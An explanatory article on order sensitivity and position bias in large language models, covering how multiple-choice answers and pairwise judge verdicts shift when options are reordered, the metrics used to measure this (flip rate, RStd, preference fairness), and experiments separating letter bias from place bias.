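# Order sensitivity and position bias in the judgements of large language models

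## How a language model chooses from a list

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Many of its practical uses involve choosing among options, such as picking the answer to a multiple-choice question, sorting a message into one of several categories, deciding which of two essays is better or ranking search results. Order sensitivity is any change in such a choice that comes only from rearranging the same options. Position bias is a narrower term for a net preference, averaged over many choices, for options in a particular place, such as first or last.

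Much other work depends on choices of this kind. Developers compare models on standard tests called benchmarks, many of which are multiple choice. One of the most common, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), has 57 tasks and nearly 14,000 questions with four options each (*Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, 2024). Developers also use model judges, which are language models that grade or compare the outputs of other models. A judge's verdicts may be used in an evaluation or as a training signal. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists learning from AI feedback among the uses of a judge that compares two texts. In web search, a model can reorder the documents that a faster system has retrieved. In other web services, a model may route a customer's message or pick a tool for a software agent (Teng, Huang and colleagues, *Prism-1*, 2026).

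People show order effects too, which is why survey designers often rotate answer options. Teng and colleagues note that web search corrects for users' tendency to click the top result when it learns from clicks. *A tale of two test setups* (2019) reports that showing physics test questions in random rather than fixed order changed which options students chose on two questions, and only among the lowest-scoring quarter. This is a looser parallel because the order of the questions changed, but the order of the options on those two questions did not.

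### Tokens and probabilities

Before a model can process a prompt (the text it receives), a program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and differences that a reader would miss can produce different tokens. *Mind the Gap* (2025) shows, for example, that in the model Llama 3.1 the letter D alone is token 35, while D together with the space before it is token 423.

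Laubrock (2026) describes the next step in *Represented but misread*. The model has several dozen layers, each of which computes an internal state for every position in the sequence. Attention allows the state at one position to draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The model uses the final layer's state at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. To write text, the system selects a token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the calculation. It can take the most probable token each time (greedy decoding) or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

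Studies of order effects often report log-odds instead of probabilities. The log-odds of one answer against another are the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For two tokens, this equals the difference between their logits. Log-odds of zero mean that the two answers are equally likely, while probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give log-odds of about 1.39 in favour of the first answer. Teng and colleagues score a candidate answer by the log-odds of "yes" against "no", log P(yes) − log P(no).

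### Reading off an answer

The most common way to get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question is to end the prompt with "Answer:", compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the next position, and take the highest. The model doesn't have to write anything. Other tokens can also receive some of the probability. Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, tested two very small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and found that the four letters received about 79% and 73% of the next-token probability, respectively. Researchers who want a probability for each option therefore divide each letter's probability by the total for all four. If A has 0.39 and the four letters together have 0.78, A's rescaled probability is 0.5.

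Small choices in this procedure change the results. *Mind the Gap* compares two versions of each letter token, with and without the leading space, in 15 models. Using the version with the space raised accuracy for nearly all of them, by more than 11 points for Qwen 2.5 72B on a test of sentence completion. It also changed which model ranked first on MMLU. Some formatting effects are therefore at least as large as an order effect of a few points, and two studies may disagree only because they read the letters differently.

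The alternative is to let the model write a reply and then find the chosen letter in it. This is often the only option with commercial models, because their providers do not release the full set of next-token scores. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared letter probabilities for open models but had to use the first generated token for GPT-3.5, because its interface returned only text.

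A model's first-token probabilities and its written answer can give different results for the same prompt. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by first-token probability and 50.8% by its written answers, while a Mistral model of the same size scored 53.2% and 53.6%. *My Answer is C* (2024) also found that first-token probabilities favoured particular options more than the written answers did. These models are old, but it is still true that a bias measured in the letter probabilities does not necessarily appear in the answers a user would see.

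Another method, the cloze format, drops the letters. The software computes the probability the model assigns to the text of each answer as a continuation of the question, and takes the most probable answer. If the prompt contains only the question, the options have no order that could affect the result. Zheng and colleagues, however, left the options listed in the prompt when they removed the letters, so the order could still matter. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluations, call the cloze format unnatural but necessary for smaller models without instruction tuning. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares the cloze and lettered formats across 22 models and eight benchmarks.

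### From a set to a sequence

The options of a multiple-choice question form an unordered set, but a language model takes its input as a sequence. Egressy and Stühmer (2025) point out in *Set-LLM* that the prompt writer therefore has to impose an order on the options.

One of the questions that Khan and colleagues used asks what would be most useful at home during a power failure. The options are flashlights with batteries, hats with sunscreen, raincoats with umbrellas, and insect spray with jackets. They showed it in several orders, among them these four, which rotate the list so that each option stands once beside each letter:

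| Letter | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | flashlights | hats | raincoats | insect spray |
| B | hats | raincoats | insect spray | flashlights |
| C | raincoats | insect spray | flashlights | hats |
| D | insect spray | flashlights | hats | raincoats |

The correct answer's letter changes from column to column (A, D, C, B), but its content stays the same. The smaller Qwen3 model chose the flashlights in all four orders. After its weights were rounded from 16 bits to 4, a common way to save memory, it answered A every time, and so recommended flashlights, hats, raincoats and insect spray in turn. Khan and colleagues picked this question by a rule designed to find a clear case, but the models often changed their answers on other questions too. Even before rounding, the smaller model gave a different answer in at least one of eight orders on 77% of the questions,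 and the larger model did so on 55%.

Four options have 24 possible orders and five have 120. Running every order of every MMLU question would take over 300,000 prompts, so most studies test only a sample of the orders. *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy* used two random shuffles, and many others use only the rotations in the table.

### Permutation invariance

A model is permutation invariant if it gives the same answer for every order of the same options. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) write the prompt as x_π = φ(q, s_π(1), …, s_π(K)), where the prompt function φ combines a question q with options s₁ to s_K in the order π. They count a model as invariant if its average performance is about equal for any two orders. Teng and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires each option's probability on each question to be identical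 in every order. Only the stricter test would detect a reordering that turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, because average performance stays the same.

A good judge should make the same decision whatever the order of the options, mainly because the order usually carries no information about the question. In the web systems that Teng and colleagues have in mind, the order comes from a database query, a page layout or a register of tools, and another component can change it without notice, or an attacker can manipulate it. If the decision then changes, the operator cannot rely on the same request getting the same treatment, which audits and stored answers both assume. Where the options are rival products or documents, a candidate should not win because of its place in the list. Invariance to order is only a minimum requirement, because a judge that always picks the longest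 answer also meets it.

The requirement does not apply when options refer to one another. "All of the above" means something different in second place than in last, and "both a) and b)" becomes false if other options move into those positions. Canaverde, Pires and colleagues (2025) met this problem while building *LegalBench.PT*, a benchmark of Portuguese law. They had to shuffle the options because GPT-4o, which had written the questions, tended to put the correct answer second. Eighteen questions had options that referred to other options. They left a question unshuffled if one option named another by its letter, and if the last option was "all" or "none of the above", they shuffled only the options before it.

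### One item, two items or the whole list

Judging and ranking tasks come in three formats. In pointwise judging, the model sees one item and scores it, for example from 1 to 9. In pairwise judging, it sees two items in the same prompt and either picks the better one or scores each. In listwise judging, it sees many items together and puts them in order. The listwise template in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) numbers the passages and asks for only those numbers in reply, from most to least relevant, such as 4 > 2.

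The prompt format determines how much the order of the candidates can affect the result. A pointwise prompt contains only one candidate, so there is no order to vary. A pairwise prompt has two possible orders, and a user can run both. A listwise prompt with twenty passages has more than two billion billion possible orders, too many to try. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani et al., 2025) accordingly rates sensitivity to input order in search as low for pointwise methods, medium for pairwise methods and high for listwise methods.

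The methods also differ in accuracy and in the number of model calls they need. To rank 100 documents, a pointwise method needs 100 calls, while comparing every pair once takes 4,950, although sorting algorithms can greatly reduce that number. Listwise methods need far fewer calls than comparing every pair, but a long list may not fit in one prompt, so the software ranks it one section at a time using a moving window. Pointwise scoring also gives up direct comparison between items. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested judges on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known human preferences. GPT-4o's best accuracy was 88.0% as a pointwise judge with the usual inference methods and 90.5% as a pairwise judge. Smaller judges often did better pointwise. The choice of method also depends on its purpose. *RealMath-Eval* (2026)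 describes pairwise judging as central to collecting preferences for training, and pointwise judging as the format for grading against a rubric, where the user needs an absolute score.

### Worked examples, reasoning and types of model

A few-shot prompt begins with a few solved examples, commonly five, that show the task and the form of the answer. A zero-shot prompt has no examples. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, often because the prompt includes the phrase "Let's think step by step". Zheng and colleagues did this with two calls, one that produced the reasoning and another that asked for the letter. Few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting both tend to raise scores. In *Mind the Gap*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 61.5% on MMLU with no examples, 63.9% with five, and 69.6% with chain-of-thought. The solved examples also have an order of their own,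 and Li and colleagues warn that the correct letters may be unevenly spread among them.

The probabilities a model judge assigns to its possible verdicts normally show how close the decision was. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o ranked two RewardBench responses, the standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 when it explained itself first. The explanation had almost determined the verdict before the model gave it, so the probability of the final token no longer showed whether the decision had been close.

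Models differ in training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning teaches it to follow requests, first by imitating example dialogues and then by producing the kind of answer that people or other models prefer. A reasoning model has learned to write a long chain of reasoning before its answer without being prompted to. Developers usually teach this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that the early rewards for DeepSeek-R1 came from simple rules, such as whether the final answer matched the known one or whether the code ran.

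Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, contains all three types. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a base model, an Instruct version that gives short, direct replies, and a Think version that generates a reasoning trace before each final answer. The developers also released the base model and the models from intermediate stages of training, so researchers can give each one the same question with its options reordered and see at which stage the effect of order changes. The type of model also limits how researchers can measure its choice. The probabilities of the option letters immediately after the question work well for a base model, but a reasoning model has not yet begun to work on the problem at that point, so researchers have to find its choice in the text it goes on to generate.

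## Order sensitivity, position bias and random variation

If a judge picks a different response after two responses are swapped, the new order may be the reason. But many models sample their words at random, so the verdict might also have changed if the judge had received the same prompt again. Even when the order is the reason, the judge may not favour either position overall, because it may pick the earlier response in some pairs and the later one in just as many others. Researchers call all of these cases "position bias", and the measures they report can give opposite impressions of the same judge.

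### Three notions, two probabilities

Suppose a judge has to choose between responses X and Y, without ties. Let a be the probability that it picks X when X comes first, and b the probability that it picks X when X comes second.

- Random variation means that a or b lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the same prompt can produce different verdicts.
- Order sensitivity means that a and b differ.
- Position bias means that a − b, averaged over many pairs, is not zero. The judge picks the response in first place with probability a in one order and 1 − b in the other, so P(first chosen) − 0.5 equals half that average.

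Random variation can occur alone, as in a judge that tosses a fair coin (a = b = 0.5). Order sensitivity can occur without random variation or position bias if the judge always answers the same prompt in the same way and its leanings towards first and second place cancel out over the pairs. Position bias always involves some order sensitivity, because if a and b are equal for every pair, their average difference is zero. It doesn't require random variation, and it can exist without changing any verdict if the order shifts the probabilities but the same response stays ahead.

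In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) tested JEV on pairs of survey answers about interest rates. JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer on a fixed list and writes no text. In 3,862 pairs, it gave its choice a probability between 0.85 and 0.95. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in only 0.03% of these pairs, but the probabilities still favoured the answer shown second by about 0.008 on average.

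### One hundred pairs in both orders

Imagine that a judge compares 100 pairs of responses, each in both orders. In 60 pairs it picks the same response both times. In 30 it picks whichever response comes first, and in 10 whichever comes second. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes:

flip rate = (pairs with a different winner after the swap) / (all pairs) = (30 + 10)/100 = 0.40

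Position consistency is one minus the flip rate, here 0.60. The position bias depends on all 200 verdicts. The response in first place wins once in each of the 60 consistent pairs and twice in each of the 30 pairs that always go to first place. That makes 120 wins out of 200, so P(first chosen) is 0.60:

net position bias = |P(first chosen) − 0.5| = (30 − 10)/200 = 0.10

If 20 of the 40 flips had favoured each position, the bias would be zero but the flip rate would still be 0.40. With only one verdict per pair, the result would depend on the order just as often in both cases. When ties are impossible, the bias cannot exceed half the flip rate, and it reaches that limit only if every flip favours the same position.

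*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives a version of this relation for any number of options. It takes the share of all answers that falls on each position and computes the standard deviation of those shares. If every option appears equally often in every position, then

standard deviation of the shares = flip rate × positional skew

where the skew is the same standard deviation computed from the flipping items alone. In the example, the 40 flipping pairs put 75% of their verdicts on first place and 25% on second. The skew is 0.25, and 0.40 × 0.25 gives 0.10 again. A correction can therefore improve the overall score without preventing a single flip, merely by spreading the flips more evenly.

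Accuracy can hide flips too. Suppose one response in each pair is correct and the judge is right on 50 of the 60 consistent pairs. Each of the 40 flipping pairs adds one right verdict and one wrong one, so the judge is right 140 times out of 200, a per-order accuracy of 70%. Both-orders accuracy, which counts a pair only if the judge is right both times, is 50%. The difference between the two accuracies is always half the flip rate.

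### Separating order from chance

A judge that ignores order can produce, on average, the same counts as the order-sensitive judge with no net bias. For example, it might always pick the same winner in 20 of the 100 pairs and choose at random for each verdict on the other 80. On average, 40 of those 80 pairs will get the same winner twice, 20 will go to first place twice and 20 to second place twice. Adding the 20 fixed pairs gives 60 consistent pairs and 40 flips, split evenly between first and second place. If the judge chose at random on all 100 pairs, its flip rate would average 0.50.

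Only repeated, identical prompts can tell these judges apart. An order-sensitive judge with no random variation never changes its verdict on a repeat. The coin-tossing judge disagrees with itself on 40% of the pairs, as often as it does after a swap. More generally, if the runs are independent and the repeats cover both orders equally,

(disagreement after a swap) − (disagreement between identical prompts) = average of (a − b)²

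Squaring removes the sign, so leanings in opposite directions add up in this difference, whereas they cancel in the position bias.

Denney and DiGiuseppe tested JEV in both ways. Swapping the answers changed its winner in 8.8% of the pairs about interest rates. Repeating 493 requests from that study unchanged gave a different winner in only 1.4%, so order caused most of the flips. A second study, with survey answers about the US debt ceiling, had almost the same flip rate, 8.5%. But, as with the 30–10 and 20–20 judges, the biases were very different. The probabilities leaned towards the second position by 0.036 in the interest-rate pairs and towards the first by 0.003 in the debt-ceiling pairs.

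A common way to summarise repeats is the repetition stability of Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*. For each prompt, they take the share of runs that gave the most frequent verdict, and then average over the prompts:

repetition stability = (1/N) Σⱼ (runs with the most frequent verdict on prompt j) / (all runs on prompt j)

Shi and colleagues ran each prompt three times. A judge that chose between two options by coin toss would score 0.75, because three tosses all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. The chance that two runs disagree is twice the difference between the score and 1. Shi and colleagues report that capable judges generally scored above 0.85, and conclude that the judges' position bias was not random variation. But at a score of 0.85, two runs of the same prompt still disagree 30% of the time, which could account for many flips. The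 conclusion is better supported for their strongest judges, which scored above 0.95.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare a pair of responses to each of 29 questions 50 times, with random sampling on. One response in each pair came from GPT-4o-mini and the other from GPT-4o, and they were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Yagubyan defines the flip rate as the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most frequent one. This is one minus the repetition stability, and it is different from the flip rate after a swap. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The median rates were much lower, at 4% and 6%, but each judge exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 questions. The question-by-question figures for GPT-4o-mini imply that two of its verdicts on the same question, drawn at random,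 would differ about 18% of the time. For the two judges together, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability.

The design cannot separate chance from order, though, because Yagubyan randomised the order from run to run and did not repeat each order separately. A judge that always chose the response shown first would split its votes about evenly between the two responses, even if its choices involved no random variation. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness in sampling, cut the rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remainder to small numerical differences on the provider's servers, but changes in order could also have produced it.

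The paper also reports a first-position bias in GPT-4o-mini, based on "A" winning the majority on 21 of the 29 questions (72%). For GPT-4.1-mini the figure was 17 (59%), which chance could easily explain. But "A" in the paper means both the response shown first and the response that GPT-4o-mini wrote, so the 72% may reflect GPT-4o-mini's preference for its own answers, as Yagubyan acknowledges. This makes the study weak evidence about order, though it is good evidence that a single verdict on a close pair is unreliable.

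### Direction, ties and scale

Since the flip rate has no direction, Shi and colleagues added a preference-fairness score. Let p be the number of pairs in which first place wins both times and r the number in which second place does. Their raw score is

r × r/(p + r) − p × p/(p + r)

They rescale it to run from −1, if every pair goes to first place, to +1, if every pair goes to second. The formula is simpler than it looks. The raw score equals (r² − p²)/(r + p), which is just r − p, so for n pairs

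preference fairness = (r − p)/n

The judge with 30 and 10 flips scores (10 − 30)/100 = −0.20. The size of this score is twice the judge's position bias, and the minus sign indicates primacy. Shi and colleagues criticised earlier work for dividing p and r by the total number of pairs because, they argued, this makes the results depend too much on the size of the dataset. But their own score is the difference between those two shares.

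Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, use a different scale with the opposite sign. Each verdict counts +1 if the response shown first wins, −1 if the one shown second wins and 0 for a tie, and the position score is the mean over both orders. Without ties, this equals 2 × (P(first chosen) − 0.5), so the same judge scores +0.20. A position score must be halved before it is compared with a net position bias.

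PRIMEAPE is a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Twelve judges, from Phi-4-mini to GPT-5, compared each pair on five criteria, including relevance, naturalness and safety, once in each order. Their mean position score was +0.14, which corresponds to a net bias of only 0.07, yet they kept 64.8% of their verdicts when the order was swapped. In 15.0% of cases they chose whichever response came first both times, and in 4.2% they chose whichever came second. The remaining changed verdicts, 16.0% of cases, must have moved between a tie and a winner. Because nearly half of the changed verdicts were not reversals, the 35.2% that changed cannot be compared directly with a flip rate from forced choices.

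A low position score did not mean that a judge was consistent:

| Judge | Position score | Verdicts kept after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.00 | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.01 | 68.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.19 | 70.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.48 | 31.1% |

Qwen3-32B had almost no net position bias but changed its verdict slightly more often than Llama 3.3 70B, which strongly favoured first place. Net bias also differed much more between criteria than consistency did. The mean position score was +0.20 for relevance and +0.06 for naturalness, while the judges kept 61.9% of their verdicts on relevance and 65.5% on naturalness. More of the flips went to second place on naturalness than on relevance, offsetting those that went to first.

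PRIMEAPE cannot show how many of these changes came from order, because most of the judges ran with random sampling on, and Mikhailov and colleagues collected one verdict per order without measuring random variation. The results also cover only the cases in which a judge gave a valid verdict in both orders. These made up 84.5% of cases overall but 54.6% for Phi-4-mini.

Ties also affect other measures. If a judge calls a tie in one order and picks the answer shown first in the other, Shi and colleagues count a full primacy pair, while the PRIMEAPE score gives it half that weight. The formula |P(first chosen) − 0.5| can show a bias where there is none if ties are kept in the total. An unbiased judge that calls ties 20% of the time picks the first answer in 40% of its verdicts, which gives an apparent bias of 0.10. A similar effect may have inflated a result in *Reliability without Validity*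 (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a test of 21 judges. It reports a position bias of 0.057 and a flip rate of 0.077 for Llama 3.3 70B on the same benchmark, but with forced choices on the same pairs, the bias could not have exceeded 0.039.

### Measures for multiple choice

The chance of seeing at least one change rises with the number of orders tested. A judge that chooses at random between two responses picks the same winner in both orders half the time. With three candidates in three orders, it picks the same winner in all three only one time in nine. Khan and colleagues tested eight orders and saw a change on 77% of questions, a figure that therefore cannot be compared with a flip rate from a single swap.

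Many multiple-choice studies report the standard deviation of recalls (RStd), which Zheng and colleagues introduced. The recall of a letter is the share of questions that the model gets right among those whose correct answer has that letter. For k letters with recalls r₁ to r_k and mean recall r̄, the formula in *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several correct options, is

RStd = √[(1/k) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)²]

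If the recalls for A, B, C and D are 80%, 70%, 60% and 70%, the RStd is √(200/4), or about 7.1 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues chose recalls over counting how often the model picks each letter because a benchmark may have more correct answers at C than at A, in which case even a perfect model would pick C more often. RStd still requires the correct answers to be randomly placed, since otherwise the questions under one letter may be harder. *Look at the Text* therefore also shuffles each question's options several times and computes the entropy of the model's answers, which is zero if the model always gives the same answer and rises as the answers spread out.

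Li and colleagues remove the problem of unequal difficulty by design. They put the correct answer at A in every question, then at B in every question, and so on, and compare the accuracy of the runs. The largest accuracy gap is

gap = (highest accuracy at any position) − (lowest accuracy at any position)

If accuracy at the four positions is 80%, 70%, 60% and 70%, the gap between the highest and lowest is 20 points. The test uses every question at every position, but it needs one full run per position.

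Even an unbiased model would usually have a nonzero RStd and gap, because each recall or accuracy is an estimate. With 250 different questions under each of four letters and a true accuracy of 70%, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 6 points between the best and worst recall. Both measures can also miss order sensitivity, since gains and losses on individual questions can cancel out. If A always comes first, neither measure can distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for the first position.

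Even the name RStd has more than one definition. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), which examines where models put the correct answer when they write questions, defines it as the standard deviation of the answer frequencies divided by 1/K, where K is the number of options. A model that answers A to every four-option question would have an RStd of 0.43 by the formula based on recalls and 1.73 by the one based on frequencies.

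### What to report together

Here are the scores the imaginary judges would get on each pairwise measure if the two order-sensitive judges had no random variation. The repetition stability scores are for three runs.

| Measure | 30 flips to first place, 10 to second | 20 flips to each place | Coin tosses on 80 pairs | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | The direction of the flips and whether order caused them |
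| Net position bias | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | Flips that cancel out, and which place benefits |
| Preference fairness | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | Flips that cancel out |
| PRIMEAPE position score | +0.20 | 0 | 0 | Flips that cancel out |
| Repetition stability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Any effect of order |

No single measure separates all three judges. The flip rate and repetition stability together identify the coin-tosser, but distinguishing the other two requires a signed measure of bias.

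Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys a judge should report its position bias along with its test-retest reliability, from at least three runs at temperature zero. They also advise switching off response caching, because the system may otherwise return a stored verdict and make the judge look perfectly stable. They are right to warn against relying on test-retest reliability alone, since Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on it with a position bias of 0.192. But their minimum protocol does not require the flip rate. The judge with 20 flips to each place would show perfect reliability and no bias, although the order decides 40% of its verdicts.

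A report on a pairwise judge should therefore give the flip rate, the signed position bias and how often the judge's verdicts differ when the same prompt is repeated. The repeats should use the same settings as the swaps. The report should also state how many orders the study used, how it counted ties and how many answers were invalid. For the same reason, multiple-choice studies should report a flip rate alongside RStd or the accuracy gap.

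How much a flip rate matters depends on how the verdicts are used. Denney and DiGiuseppe combined thousands of JEV's comparisons into a score for each survey answer. The scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982, even though the winner differed between the two orders in 8.8% of comparisons. Someone who relies on the verdict for a single pair doesn't benefit from this averaging.

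## Preference for a letter and preference for a place in multiple choice

In multiple choice, a model that answers B too often may favour either the letter B or the second place, because B normally labels the second option. Label bias, also called token bias, is a preference for an answer symbol regardless of the text it stands for or where it appears. Selection bias is the combined effect of letter and place.

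In *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering over research papers, the system answered 50 questions and chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although the correct answers were probably spread about evenly. D was always the last option, so the counts fit a preference for the letter D and a preference for last place equally well. *PageRecall* responded by asking each question in three orders and taking a majority vote, which works against both preferences.

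A developer who can run a question in several orders therefore doesn't need to know which preference caused the bias. The distinction matters more when the options have no letters. If models mostly favour letters, removing them should solve the problem, and lists that never had letters should be fairly safe, but we can't assume either if models favour places.

A simple way to write the problem down is to give each option a score with three parts, and to assume that the model picks the option with the highest score:

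score = v(text) + λ(letter) + ρ(place)

The term v is the model's preference for the content of an answer, λ its preference for the letter and ρ its preference for the place. In the usual format A always comes first, so λ and ρ affect the answers only through sums such as λ(A) + ρ(first), and many different values of λ and ρ produce the same answers. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary the letters and places independently.

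### Moving the correct answers

Zheng and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on this question, with 20 models of 2023 from the Llama, Vicuna, Falcon and GPT-3.5 families. They first moved the correct answer of every MMLU question to A, then to B, and so on. These are the accuracies, in percent, for four of the models:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
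| llama-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| falcon-inst-40B | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| llama-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

llama-30B scored 27 points more with the answers at A than at D. With the answers at A it also beat GPT-3.5, which had led by 14 points in the original order. The models did not share a favourite. In a sample with 250 correct answers under each letter, llama-30B picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 picked C most often, at 32.3%. Models of different sizes from the same family also differed, even though they had the same training data. Zheng and colleagues therefore doubted that the bias simply reflects how often each letter is the right answer in the training text.

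This experiment measures only the sum of the two preferences, because the letters stayed in their usual places.

### Shuffling and removing the letters

Zheng and colleagues ran two tests to separate preference for a letter from preference for a place. In one, they left the option texts where they were and shuffled the letters beside them, so that a list might read B, D, A, C from top to bottom. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model choose an option by its text. They measured the bias by RStd, the standard deviation of the recalls. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, RStd was 5.5 points in the usual format, 5.1 with the letters shuffled and 1.0 with the letters removed.

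Their case for label bias as the main cause rests on four premises:

1. When the letters are in random places, a preference for a place helps every letter equally. Any remaining difference between the letters' recalls must come from label bias.
2. Shuffling hardly changed RStd, so label bias alone can produce a bias of about the observed size.
3. Without letters there is no label bias, so any remaining difference between places must come from position bias.
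4. Removing the letters took away most of the bias, so position bias contributes little.

For GPT-3.5 the numbers fit together well. Suppose that letters and places each raise or lower the recalls by fixed amounts, with standard deviations L and P. Then

RStd² = L² + P² + 2C

where C is the covariance of the two effects, which is negative if the favoured letters tend to stand in disfavoured places. Taking L = 5.1 from the shuffling test, P = 1.0 from the removal test and C = 0 gives an RStd of 5.2, close to the 5.5 in the usual format.

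Other models fit less well. Removing the letters lowered RStd on MMLU by 6.4 points on average, and for llama-13B it fell from 17.4 to 2.6. But for llama-30B it fell only from 8.5 to 7.0, and for llama-2-13B it rose from 7.5 to 9.6. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the two biases may have partly cancelled out in models like the last two, which would mean a negative C. A model with a low RStd in the usual format can therefore still have two large preferences. Zheng and colleagues call label bias a primary cause and say position bias is present but irregular, depending on the model and the task.

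The second premise also holds only if the model's preference for particular letters is as strong when they are shuffled as when they are in order. This is hard to check, because shuffling made the format less natural and lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 3.3 points, and a similar RStd does not prove that the model still favoured the same letters. Replacing A to D with other ordered labels changed RStd more than shuffling did, lowering it to 3.8 with the digits 1 to 4 and raising it to 8.1 with letters in brackets.

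### Rare symbols and a change of scoring

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, repeated the shuffling test with 11 models and found it inconclusive. Their version differed slightly in that they moved each option together with its letter, but like the original, it put the letters in random places. RStd rose in five models and fell in six. It rose from 8.5 to 23.7 in Llama 2 7B and fell from 11.0 to 1.9 in Llama 2 70B Chat.

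By Zheng and colleagues' reasoning, a fall as large as the one in Llama 2 70B Chat would suggest that place caused much of the bias. Their removal test supports this, since the model's RStd was still 7.0 without letters, more than half of the original 12.8. Label bias therefore dominated in GPT-3.5 but not in all models of the time.

Alzahrani and colleagues then replaced A to D with symbols that are rare in text and have no natural order: œ, §, ü and a Cyrillic letter. On the full MMLU, RStd rose in ten of the 11 models and stayed the same in Llama 2 70B, whereas it should have fallen if the bias came only from familiarity with particular letters. In the small model phi-2, RStd reached 39.1 and accuracy dropped from 54% to 30%. But each symbol still had a fixed place, so this result alone does not show whether the models were biased towards particular new symbols or particular places.

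Shuffling the rare symbols as well should have settled this, but the results were again mixed. RStd fell by almost half in Llama 2 70B Chat, from 29.5 to 15.8, and rose slightly in Llama 2 7B. Alzahrani and colleagues concluded that models always favour some symbols and that shuffling changes the bias unpredictably, but they acknowledge that they could not measure how much symbol bias and position bias each contribute. The test used only about 300 questions from three MMLU subjects. With so few questions under each symbol, chance alone would produce an RStd of at least 4 or 5 points, so the smaller changes mean little.

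A more serious objection to the removal test is that it changed both the prompt and the scoring. When the options have no letters, a model can't answer with one, so for the open models Zheng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the option texts, adjusted for length. Alzahrani and colleagues kept the letters in the prompt but scored the option texts, and RStd still fell in nine of 11 models, for example from 16.1 to 3.5 in Llama 2 7B Chat.

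This result is compatible with label bias, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a leaning towards certain letters when the model has to produce one. When the option texts are scored, the model doesn't have to produce a letter, whether or not the prompt contains letters. But this scoring method may also be less sensitive to an option's place, which undermines the fourth premise. Accuracy fell in every model, by 4 to 17 points, so the text probabilities were a poorer guide to what the models knew. These probabilities may depend heavily on how natural each option sounds, which does not change with the order.

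The objection has less force for GPT-3.5. It wrote out the option it had chosen, and its accuracy fell by only half a point.

### Reversing letters and order separately

A cleaner approach keeps the answer format and changes one thing at a time. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, compared the usual prompt with three altered ones. For four options w, x, y and z, the prompts look like this:

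| Place | Usual prompt | Letters reversed | Order reversed | Texts reversed under fixed letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A. w | D. w | D. z | A. z |
| Second | B. x | C. x | C. y | B. y |
| Third | C. y | B. y | B. x | C. x |
| Fourth | D. z | A. z | A. w | D. w |

Reversing the letters leaves every text in its place. A model that always picks the first option would still choose w, while a model that always answers A would switch from w to z. Reversing the order keeps each text with its letter, so the model that always answers A would stay with w and the one that always picks the first option would switch to z. The last column shows the ordinary kind of reordering, under which both models would switch.

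Wei and colleagues measured the flip rate on six benchmarks for PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5. Reversing the order of the options changed more answers than reversing their letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the flip rate was 31.0% when the order was reversed and 24.2% when the letters were. This seems to contradict what Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-3.5, but the two groups used different versions of the model. Both findings can also be true of the same model, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in RStd but not in the flip rate.

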